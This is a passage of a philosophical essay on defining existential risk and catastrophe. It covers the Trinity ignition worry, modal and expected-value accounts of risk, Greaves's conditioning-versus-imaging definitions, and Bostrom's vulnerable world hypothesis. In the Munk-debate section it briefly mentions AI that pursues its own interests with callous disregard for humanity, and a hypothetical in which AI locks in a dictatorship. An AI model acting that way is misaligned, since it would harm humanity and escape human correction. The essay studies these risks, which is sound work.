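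Another proposal is to lower the threshold as the stakes rise. A three in a million chance of a sprained ankle is negligible, but the same chance of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton's limit was therefore less cautious than it sounds. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, went further in 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

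But if the stakes include all the value of humanity's future, they may be so large that the probability threshold falls almost to zero, and even a toaster would again count as an existential threat. Another commenter on the Center for AI Safety newsletter suggested a solution, noting that it was also possible, in the same weak sense, that the atmosphere would ignite because the physicists did *not* detonate the bomb. So besides a possible disaster with terrible stakes, we need a reason to think the disaster is more likely if we go ahead than if we don't.

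This seems to answer the objection better than any fixed probability threshold. Nobody has a reason to think that making the toaster is more dangerous than not making it, so the unknown risks of each roughly cancel out. In the summer of 1942 there was such a reason for the bomb, because Teller had described a mechanism for catastrophe that needed the bomb's heat. Some technologies will still count as threats because of a specific mechanism with a tiny probability, but that is tolerable if we say how small the threat is. A threshold is then useful for deciding when to act, but it does not have to be part of the definition of a threat.

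### How easily it could have happened

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard rejects the assumption behind both kinds of threshold, that risk is a matter of probability. On his modal account, the risk of an event depends on how easily it could have happened. Philosophers call the ways the world might have been "possible worlds", and a possible world is nearer to the actual one if less would have to change to bring it about. An event is high-risk if it happens in some nearby world, and low-risk if it happens only in distant ones.

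Pritchard argues for this with an example of two bombs hidden in a populated area. One will explode if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw. The other will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. He stipulates that the odds are fourteen million to one for each bomb. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier, because it would explode if just a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas the other bomb requires three bizarre events.

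The account has some appeal as a definition of a threat. On this account, the submarine B-59 was so dangerous in 1962 because Arkhipov could easily have been aboard another vessel. The account would also rule out the toaster without a numerical threshold, provided that a world in which a toaster ends civilisation is very unlike ours. And it avoids the problem of small risks adding up, since the possibility that either of two disasters happens is only as near as the nearer of the two.

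Ebert and colleagues are not convinced by the two-bomb example. In their survey of 105 people, respondents tended to prefer the horse-and-football bomb, but most judged the risks equal. Those who found the lottery bomb riskier may have found its trigger easier to imagine, or may not have believed the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 against a similar ten-goal football upset. If all three events needed to trigger the horse-and-football bomb are that unlikely and independent, its chance of exploding is one in 125 billion, and ordinary probability explains why people prefer it.

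Their main criticism, which does not depend on the survey, is that on the modal account anything that actually happens was at the highest possible risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. They imagine someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia, which may contain asbestos. If it does, the modal risk is as high as it can be, so the risk can be low only if the wall contains none. The person therefore cannot judge that the risk is low without taking a view on whether the wall contains asbestos, which is the question that prompted the worry.

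Pritchard replied that his critics had confused the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. The person with the drill can use the available evidence to judge how close the dangerous worlds are, and may reasonably judge them distant. Martin Smith, one of the critics, answered in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that this does not help. He compared it to advice to go ahead as long as no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos. Only someone who can reasonably conclude that about every wall could use the advice, and that person already knows enough about this one. Advice to drill if the modal risk is low has the same fault, because people often need to judge that a risk is low while admitting that the bad thing may be there.

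This objection seems decisive for anyone who has to decide about a new technology. A regulator who thinks there is a one in a million chance of catastrophe wants to call the risk low without promising that the catastrophe won't happen. The modal account also brings back the problem of the bicycle bell that led through a chain of births to a permanent tyranny. Because the tyranny actually happened, the account implies that the risk of it was as high as possible when somebody rang the bell. The account would also count a bomb wired to a lottery with a trillion trillion combinations as a serious risk, because only a few balls would need to fall differently to set it off. Closeness captures something about near misses, but it can't replace probability. Ebert and colleagues keep evidential probability alongside another conception of risk, based on what would be normal given the evidence.

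The modal account supports Bethe's view of Trinity. If igniting the atmosphere would have required different laws of nature, it doesn't happen in any nearby possible world, regardless of how worried Compton was.

### Whose evidence, and when

If risk depends on evidence, two people can be right to assess it differently. *An objection to the modal account of risk* gives the example of two people who have bet that a coin will land heads. One has not seen the result and says there is a high risk of tails, while the other has seen that it landed heads and says there is no risk. Each is right relative to their own evidence, but anyone who wants advice should ask the person who has seen the result.

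Smith complicates the example by supposing that the coin has two heads and neither person knows it. In one sense, the first person was wrong and there was never any risk of tails. We sometimes judge a risk using important facts that nobody knew at the time, such as how the coin was made. This may be why Bethe and Bostrom can both sound right, since Bethe took the physics of nitrogen into account and Bostrom considered only what people knew. But Smith does not count the result itself among these facts, because then every event that happened would have been certain and every event that did not would have carried no risk. People who call a technology a threat only if catastrophe follows make this mistake, because they judge the risk by its result.

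In 1942 some people had more of the relevant evidence than others. Bethe had done a calculation that Compton had not seen. Ord quotes the German armaments minister Albert Speer as saying that Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the possibility that the earth under his rule could become a glowing star. The public did not know about the danger, although they would have died too.

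The evidence that matters most for a decision is what the people making it knew or could reasonably have found out. If only what they knew counted, a group could make its project count as safer by refusing to investigate. Ord criticises the Trinity physicists on roughly these grounds. Secrecy ruled out external review, and because the physicists wanted the bomb for their country, they were vulnerable to motivated thinking. He suggests that they could have appointed one team to argue that the test was too dangerous and asked another to analyse the problem independently. He also doubts that a single nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough.

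A claim that something was a threat therefore needs a date. Bostrom dates the risk to the detonation, but by then Bethe and his colleagues had been reassured for nearly three years, and only a small doubt remained. The example works better for the short time in the summer of 1942 between Teller's question and Bethe's answer.

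## Defining catastrophe by loss of expected value

Under the definitions so far, a catastrophe either happens or does not, and probability matters only when we ask how dangerous something is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* includes probability in the definition of catastrophe itself, so an event can be an existential catastrophe because of what it makes likely, even if the worst never happens.

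They reached this definition through two stories about dictatorship. In one, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and its surveillance makes escape impossible. Thousands of years later a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades, and nobody survives. The takeover did most of the damage, because after it humanity was bound to die out from one cause or another. If "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, though, the catastrophe would be the eruption. Bostrom's 2013 definition correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe, since it permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

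In the other story, humanity has a slight chance of escaping, so it is unclear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Excluding it would leave out something we have the same reasons to prevent. But if it counts and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary", since the regime shrinks it without eliminating it. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

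Suppose humanity's future has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 80. A regime then takes over, leaving a 1% chance that humanity fully recovers its earlier prospects and otherwise a future no better than extinction. Expected value falls to 0.8. This 99% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, even if the regime later falls and humanity recovers.

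If the regime later closes off the last chance of escape, expected value falls again, from 0.8 to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, although the loss is less than one unit and more than 79 were lost in the takeover. Their definition measures a loss against the expected value just before it. This seems reasonable from the point of view of the people under the regime, since that 1% was their only remaining chance of escape.

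The definition can also count events as catastrophes when most people would never notice them. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of settling the galaxy, which would be worth 10,000, and will otherwise have a future on Earth worth 10. An event that rules out settlement destroys about 91% of the expected value, even though settlement would probably never have happened anyway. In the online replies to *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter hesitated to call a loss of this kind a catastrophe. Another answered that this was exactly what Bostrom had in mind, because humanity could get stuck in a future that was good for billions of people and still miss most of what it might have had. A further complaint was that the definition depends entirely on what "value" means. That is true, but Bostrom's definition depends just as much on what "desirable future development" means.

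### Which probabilities change, and how

Greaves starts from nearly the same definition (her 4.1), but specifies the expected value "of the future of humanity". This wording, like that of her outcome definition, leaves out aliens whom we never affect.

We still need to settle which probabilities to use when calculating expected value, and what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss. The value of each possible future is fixed, so an event can change expected value only by changing how likely those futures are.

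Greaves shows that the obvious way to use evidential probabilities, comparing someone's probabilities before and after an event, misses some existential catastrophes and counts other events as catastrophes when they aren't. If everyone dies, nobody is left whose probabilities could change. A dictatorship might be permanent without anyone having evidence of it, so people could reasonably go on expecting to recover. If they found the evidence years later, their expectations would collapse even though nothing had got worse at that point. If we used people's actual confidence instead of their evidence, even a tingling finger could be an existential catastrophe, provided it made someone pessimistic enough.

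So instead of waiting for the probabilities to change, we can take them as they stand at one time and work out what they would be given the event. The familiar way to do this is conditioning, which updates probabilities as if one had learned that the event occurred. Greaves's Definition 4.2 says that an event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to a person and a time, if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|X)])

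Here p stands for that person's evidential probabilities at that time, and E[V, p] is the expected value of the future under those probabilities. p(·|C) is the same probabilities conditioned on C. X is the proposition that humanity immediately but painlessly goes extinct, and α is a large fraction. The left side is the expected value lost through C, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through immediate extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If extinction is worth zero, the takeover in the example loses 79.2 in expected value, which exceeds the 90% threshold of 72, so it meets the definition.

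### Secret lock-in

Greaves illustrates a flaw in conditioning with a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Let D be the possible event that humanity discovers compelling evidence that the regime is permanent.

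Suppose people's evidence gives a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 80 if it isn't, so expected value is 72. Conditioning on D might raise the chance of permanence to 95%, which would leave an expected value of 4. D therefore reduces expected value by about 94% and counts as an existential catastrophe. But it seems more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over and that D only gave people evidence of it.

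Greaves thinks this result is tolerable. It wouldn't lead anyone to waste money on preventing D, because plausibly no one can make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. She would still prefer to say that D is evidence of a catastrophe without being one, and imaging makes this possible.

Imaging gives the probabilities that would hold if an event were made to occur, leaving its past causes alone, while conditioning gives the probabilities after learning that the event occurred. For example, learning that a barometer's needle has dropped makes rain more likely, but pushing the needle down yourself does not. Conditioning discards every possible world in which the event doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each such world to the worlds that might have resulted if the event had happened there.

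In Secret lock-in, imaging on D moves the 10% for a permanent regime to worlds in which the regime is permanent and people find evidence of it. The other 90% goes to worlds in which the regime can still fall but people find convincing, misleading evidence that it can't. Expected value stays at 72, so D is not a catastrophe. Imaging excludes reasoning backwards from evidence to its cause, so we can't object that the regime would probably be permanent if people found such evidence.

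Imaging comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it on Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Imaging favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the box. Philosophers still argue about the right choice. Someone who would take only the closed box could still accept imaging for defining catastrophe, since it is hard to deny that hearing about a catastrophe differs from causing one.

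Greaves's Definition 4.3 therefore replaces conditioning with imaging throughout:

E[V, p] − E[V, p imaged on C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p imaged on X])

The change matters for technologies as well as dictatorships. Suppose a safety test reveals that a machine already in use will probably kill everyone. Under conditioning, the test result counts as an existential catastrophe. Imaging attributes the loss of expected value to the machine instead, and the test can even count as an improvement if the warning gives people time to switch the machine off.

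### Old catastrophes

Imaging and conditioning both have trouble with past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody has known about it since. Someone asking in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe is already certain that it happened, so neither operation changes their probabilities. The loss of expected value comes out as zero, and the dictatorship seems not to have been an existential catastrophe.

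Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". One answer is that the past tense matters. When we say the dictatorship *was* a catastrophe, we judge it by the evidence people had before it began, and on that evidence it destroyed nearly all expected value. Similarly, when we ask whether inventing the atomic bomb was a catastrophe, we should start from what people knew beforehand, because today's probabilities already reflect the bomb's existence.

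She also compares the difficulty to a well-known one in the philosophy of science. If evidence supports a theory by making it more probable, a fact already known for certain can't support any theory. Yet the oddity in Mercury's orbit was clearly good evidence for Einstein's general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it for decades before the theory explained it. She argues that this problem must have a solution, which should work for old catastrophes too.

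Going back to the earlier evidence doesn't always help. Suppose that before a takeover, everyone had good reason to expect the regime to collapse within a year, but it turned out to be permanent. By the earlier evidence, the takeover was a brief misfortune, and by the later evidence it is already known, so it doesn't lower expected value any further. We can get the right answer by asking about "a permanent takeover" instead of "a takeover", which makes permanence part of the event. But then the verdict depends on how we describe what happened, which is awkward for a definition.

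### Chances in place of evidence

A different approach uses objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended in 2015. The forum commenter who objected that expected value depends on somebody's state of mind was therefore attacking a version they had not proposed. A chance can change without anyone noticing, so we no longer need conditioning or imaging to say what the event does. We can simply compare the chances before and after. On Greaves's Definition 4.4, an existential catastrophe occurs between times t₁ and t₂ if

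E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₂] > α × (E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₁ imaged on X])

where p₁ and p₂ are the objective chances at the two times. (Her working paper prints t₂ in the last term, but the text around the formula measures the loss against the value of the future as of t₁.)

This definition handles Secret lock-in well. The chance of recovery fell when the regime locked itself in, whether or not anybody knew, and discovering the lock-in can't lower it further. The definition also handles old catastrophes, because if the chance fell in 2010, it remains true that it fell then.

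Greaves takes these chances from theories about larger things, such as people and governments, rather than from microphysics. As an example, she uses the Cuban missile crisis, presenting an estimate attributed to President Kennedy, between one in three and even, as the chance of all-out nuclear war.

Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, traces that figure to Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who reported it as the odds of war, and says Kennedy gave it after the crisis. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another member of the crisis committee, recalled that they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Kennedy's odds are 33 to 50 times higher than Bundy's, though the two men had much the same information. These estimates look like personal judgements, so we can't simply treat any of them as the actual probability.

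All three also lacked an important piece of evidence, because the Americans didn't know that the Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who thought, partly because of the torpedo, that the risk on the worst day was far above one in 100, and above the one in ten suggested by another official, Paul Nitze. He also pointed to the Cuban anti-aircraft gunners, who were firing at live targets for the first time and improving by the hour. The torpedo would have affected the objective chance of war in 1962, but not the White House's evidential probability. So Bundy may have reasoned well from what he knew and still been badly wrong about the objective chance.

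We can learn something about such chances afterwards. Hellman compares the nuclear record to repeated tosses of a coin of unknown weighting. If every toss immediately fell on the safe side, that would suggest the coin was heavily weighted towards safety. A toss that teetered on its edge suggests otherwise, and Hellman thinks the coin clearly teetered in 1962.

The remaining problem is that there are many higher-level theories, and they can give different chances for the same event. A theory of superpower crises might have given a substantial chance that someone aboard the submarine B-59 would launch its torpedo, while a detailed account of Arkhipov's character might have made a launch unlikely once he was aboard. Greaves suggests that chances could still work if one level of description is the right one for this purpose, or if whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on the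 level. She finds this unhelpfully complicated and leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging, though she thinks readers who are more troubled by old catastrophes could reasonably choose chances. Another advantage of evidential probabilities is that people can use them when deciding about a new technology.

### What "potential" could mean

Most writers have kept the older wording. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, define existential risk from AI by outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's potential. Greaves treats Bostrom's and Ord's versions of this definition (numbered 5.1 and 5.2) as essentially equivalent. Whether these versions differ from a definition in terms of expected value depends on what "potential" means.

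Potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. In this sense, potential can fall but never rise, because an impossible future can't later become possible. Skipping a party, for example, may permanently rule out a life with someone you would have met there. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that made the best remaining future drastically worse.

Greaves rejects this reading because hardly anything becomes impossible. Even after extinction, there is a minuscule probability that a quantum fluctuation will reassemble humanity atom by atom. If that possibility counts, no event reduces our potential, and even extinction isn't an existential catastrophe.

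We could exclude quantum miracles by counting only realistic possibilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this loosely when it refers to the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop". But a realistic possibility is one with a high enough probability, so the definition now depends on probabilities too. And a realistic possibility can still be unlikely. In Greaves's *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, the dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown, so the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. Anyone who judges potential by the best case alone would have to say that the takeover had not reduced humanity's potential.

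Greaves takes this to show that moving a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones must sometimes be enough for an existential catastrophe. Expected value is the usual measure of such a shift. If "potential" means expected value, defining catastrophe as a loss of potential is equivalent to defining it as a loss of expected value, and she thinks it is less confusing to say "expected value".

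A third reading is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. This accounts for bad luck but assumes that humanity chooses well. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about, including permanent dictatorship, are bad because we don't expect it to. Her objection works if "humanity" includes the dictators, since their best policy is to step down, and so the takeover destroys very little expected value on this reading. The objection is weaker if only their subjects choose, because even the best resistance might have just a 1% chance of succeeding.

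The best-policy reading has one advantage over a definition in terms of expected value, which, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out, requires a view about how well the future is already likely to go. Suppose an event limits humanity to a future worth 20. An optimist who had expected a future worth 80 will see a loss of 75%, while a pessimist who had expected one worth 25 will see a loss of 20%. They could agree completely about what the event did but disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. This seems a real drawback of Greaves's definition, though a smaller one than having to say that the takeover with an escape hatch destroyed no potential.

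Her preferred definition also requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. Without the word "permanent", the definition would include an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who suffer unrelieved torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this could lower expected value as much as extinction would.

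Adding the word "permanent" does not change the verdict on a takeover that humanity later escapes. A loss is permanent in Greaves's sense if it lowers expected welfare across the whole of humanity's possible future, and the takeover does this at the time it happens. The sadist lowers expected welfare only until 2200, so that loss is not permanent. An online commentary on Greaves welcomed the condition for a different reason: it excludes human extinction if another intelligent species later takes our place. The commentary put the chance that a repeat of the dinosaurs' extinction would be an existential catastrophe at only about 0.05%. The figure depends on the assumption that intelligent life would take about 132 million years on average to evolve again, which is hard to establish from a single example.

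### Applying the test to an invention

Suppose again that the future is worth 80 in expectation, and that someone builds an invention that adds a 5% chance of extinction and changes nothing else. Expected value falls to 95% of 80, or 76. One twentieth is not a large fraction to lose, so the invention's arrival is not an existential catastrophe. The invention still carries existential risk, because the extinction that might follow would be an existential catastrophe.

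A 5% loss of the expected value of humanity's future is enormous, and it can occur without any risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the effect of an action into two parts. If the future has no value after a catastrophe, its expected value is P × K, where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we do. The paper calls a change in P existential impact and a change in K trajectory impact.

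The paper's example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all of civilisation's future 5% worse through authoritarian control. If humanity's future without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would therefore reduce existential risk but still be the worse option. Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, but the world government example does not fit that pattern.

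Now suppose the invention adds a 95% chance of extinction. Expected value falls from 80 to 4, a 95% loss, so the invention's arrival is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

If a takeover with a 1% chance of recovery is an existential catastrophe from the day it happens, it seems inconsistent to wait for the outcome before calling an invention that leaves a 5% chance of survival one too. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing either event should treat it as almost as bad as certain extinction.

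But expected value misses a difference between the two cases. After the takeover, people live under tyranny unless something unlikely frees them. After the invention, life goes on as before, and people have so far lost only their safety. Even if the machine never hurts anyone, this definition implies that an existential catastrophe took place on the day it was finished. Convergence Analysis notes that discussions of existential catastrophe usually concern events such as nuclear war, which have a fairly clear beginning and end and cause destruction that people would notice, and asks whether a catastrophe has to look like that. It probably doesn't, since a quiet takeover could be as bad as a war, but it is harder to accept that a catastrophe could occur without anything bad ever happening to anyone.

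The verdict also distorts estimates of risk. Suppose α is 50% and there are two possible inventions, each with a 10% chance of being built. The first would cause extinction with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 40%, so the chances of extinction are 6% and 4%. But the arrival of the first already counts as an existential catastrophe, so the existential risk from it is 10%, while the risk from the second is still 4%. Setting α at 90% makes the distortion much smaller but does not remove it.

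The verdict is therefore acceptable as a measure of how much the invention damages humanity's prospects, but it is a poor use of the word "catastrophe". Calling the invention an extreme existential threat is clearer, and keeps "catastrophe" for the extinction it would probably cause.

The expected-value definition also doesn't help someone who thinks that a technology is a threat only if catastrophe follows. They would have to call the 95% invention a threat whatever happened next, because its arrival was the catastrophe, but the 5% invention would be a threat only if it went on to cause extinction. Surviving a technology would then show that it had never been a threat, but only if the danger had been below some chosen fraction, which would be strange.

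### Existential eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Greaves requires the gain to be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe, and Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a candidate.

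The idea makes it easier to call the takeover a catastrophe even if humanity recovers from it. If the regime falls against odds of 99 to one, expected value rises from 0.8 back to 80, so we can say that an existential catastrophe happened and an existential eucatastrophe then reversed it. Greaves likes this description because it explains why almost any sacrifice to prevent the takeover would have been justified, yet is consistent with the takeover's effects turning out far less bad than people had reason to expect.

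It can do the same for the 95% invention if somebody finds a way to make the invention safe, which raises expected value from 4 to 80 and is clearly a eucatastrophe. But suppose the danger resembled the fear of igniting the atmosphere, and a later calculation shows that the invention could never have hurt anyone. Under imaging, the calculation therefore counts only as news, like the discovery of the secret lock-in, because it reveals that the invention is safe without making it safe. Humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe that did no harm, and then recovered from it without a eucatastrophe. Using objective chances avoids this problem, since the chance of disaster was always zero and the invention's arrival was never a catastrophe.

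There may also be no event to point to if the danger merely passes. Greaves says it is natural to count the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not humanity's failure ever to settle one. A century in which a dangerous machine happens to kill nobody looks more like the failure to settle. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about a planet where life could have arisen but didn't. They think it is clearer to say that it missed a eucatastrophe than that it had a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

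Judging an invention by its overall effect on expected value can also hide the risk that someone asking whether it is a threat wants to know about. Suppose an invention has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise makes the future worth 320. Its arrival doubles expected value from 80 to 160, so by Greaves's standard it is an existential eucatastrophe. If everyone then dies, that is an existential catastrophe, but the arrival still counts as a eucatastrophe. Greaves's own examples of possible future eucatastrophes include "friendly" advanced AI, but calling the AI "friendly" assumes that it has already turned out well.

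## What the "if" in a conditional threat refers to

The claim that a technology is a conditional threat covers only the futures in which certain conditions hold, so someone who makes it does not have to average the technology's good and bad futures. But people rarely say what the conditions are. "Engineered viruses are an existential threat" could mean that such a virus would probably end humanity if somebody made it, if somebody made and released it, or if somebody released it and nobody managed to contain it.

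One of these conditions can be met while another is not. A laboratory could make a virus and keep it in a freezer forever, and a released virus could die out because a vaccine worked. A risk estimate therefore means little until we know which conditions it assumes.

### One technology, three figures

Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a certain machine. If somebody does, there is a 25% chance that nobody responds effectively, for example by installing a working safeguard. Without an effective response, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 65%. With one, it is 5%. If nobody builds the machine, it can't cause a catastrophe.

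The risk if somebody builds the machine is the average of 65% and 5%, weighted by how likely an effective response is:

0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20

The unconditional risk also allows for the chance that nobody builds it:

0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10

| What we assume | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds the machine and nobody responds effectively | 65% |
| Somebody builds the machine | 20% |
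| Neither | 10% |

Two people can agree about how dangerous a machine is and how likely it is to be built, yet give different figures for its risk. One may say 65%, meaning the risk if it is built, while the other says 10%, having allowed for the chance that it never will be. People can also give the same figure and disagree. Someone who thinks the machine has a 50% chance of being built, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, puts the overall risk at 10%. So does someone who is certain it will be built but thinks it would be half as dangerous. Their figures would differ only once the machine was built, when the first person's would rise to 20% and the second's would stay at 10%.

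A government deciding whether to pay for a response should compare 65% with 5%. When deciding whether to allow the machine, it should compare 20% with zero. The 10% figure is for people who only want to know humanity's prospects.

If a conditional threat is something that would *probably* cause catastrophe, the machine qualifies only if we assume that nobody responds effectively. But almost anything qualifies under grim enough conditions. For example, kitchen knives would devastate humanity if everybody attacked the nearest person with one. That is true but useless, because there is no real chance of it happening. Multi-step estimates of the risk from AI deal with this problem by giving each condition a probability and multiplying these probabilities.

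"If left unchecked" also calls for imaging rather than conditioning. Imagine another machine, which has an even chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, people notice warning signs and respond nine times out of ten, and if it is harmless, nobody responds. Conditioning treats the lack of a response as evidence that the machine is harmless, which cuts the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 9%. But someone who asks what would happen if the machine were left unchecked wants to keep the machine as it is and take away only the response. Imaging does this, so the chance that the machine is dangerous stays at 50%.

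Suppose somebody builds the first machine and nothing terrible happens. There is about an 11% chance that the response was ineffective and humanity was lucky. More probably, the response worked. In that case, as with the Year 2000 bug, the outcome does not test the claim about what would have happened without the response.

### Taking the response for granted

Some of the speakers at the Munk debate on AI seem to have disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about how people would respond to the problem. In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes describes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as suggesting that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, on the other side, wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it.

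Byrnes compares this to fires in a city, which seldom spread from building to building because fire departments and fire codes stop them. An outside observer can reasonably say that spreading fires are not a huge problem in practice, but the chief of the fire department thinks about them constantly. The chief can't use the observer's low estimate to decide whether to go to work, because that estimate is based on the chief going to work.

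The observer's figure can also become wrong if too many people rely on it. Suppose that confidence in a solution makes people careless, and the chance that nobody responds effectively to the first machine rises from 25% to 75%. The risk if somebody builds the machine then rises from 20% to 50%, although the machine is the same. The observer of the city at least has good evidence about the response, because fire departments have put out many fires, but nobody has a record like that for a technology that does not exist yet.

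Byrnes thinks that this accounted for only a little of the confusion in the debate. It doesn't apply to the fourth speaker, Melanie Mitchell, who rejected the idea of any existential risk in the foreseeable future. Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about the facts. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, while Byrnes expects LeCun's approach to produce AI that pursues its own interests with callous disregard for humanity. So even if they stated every condition, they would still disagree about how likely an effective response is.

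### Black balls and defaults

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most developed conditional definition. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one so far.

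Bostrom illustrates the idea with "easy nukes". He imagines a discovery in the 1930s that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but researchers elsewhere would rediscover the method and people would hide some of the materials. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. In fact a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so he counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball.

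Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few of these actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm.

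Devastation here means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is well short of an existential catastrophe, though Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that uses existential catastrophe as the threshold. Under the hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely only if development continues and the default condition persists, so Bostrom stresses that it does not imply civilisation is doomed. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

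This definition is better than one that assumes the worst possible use, because it takes into account what people like us would actually do with a technology. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a virus that would kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Some black balls could cause a catastrophe even if nobody had unusual motives. A weapon that made it safe to strike first could tempt ordinary governments into a nuclear war, and a physics experiment could accidentally destroy the planet after everyone involved had judged the risk worth taking.

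The meaning of the "if" depends heavily on the word "default". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, remarks that Bostrom defines the default condition mostly by what it lacks. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the definition seems to beg the question. All three features of the default condition matter only after a dangerous invention has appeared, whereas Ćirković would rather direct research itself. He suggests mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He also calls the condition that "technological development continues" ambiguous. This seems right, since development could continue in some directions and stop in others.

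The word "sufficiently" is a bigger problem. Bostrom explains that how far the default condition has to change depends on the particular danger, so civilisation has apparently left it sufficiently once it has changed enough to prevent the devastation. But any danger will do its damage unless somebody does enough to prevent it. The hypothesis isn't empty, because the default condition describes something like the present world. We can ask what people with today's police, treaties and motives would do with easy nukes, and the answer is not trivial.

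Using today's institutions as the baseline is still a choice. Someone who expects much stronger institutions by the time an invention arrives could call it grey while Bostrom calls it black, even if they agree about what the invention would do under either set of institutions. "By default" also differs from "if left unchecked". Today's world has police forces and treaties, so the default includes some attempt at a response. In the machine example, if the 25% chance of no effective response reflects what existing institutions would manage, the default risk is 20%, not 65%.

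### Fragile things that never break

Fragility, solubility and being poisonous are what philosophers call dispositions. A glass is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing a thing actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. If being a threat is a disposition, a technology could have been a threat even if it never caused a catastrophe.

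On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. A disposition then looks just like a conditional threat, but the analysis has problems in three kinds of case.

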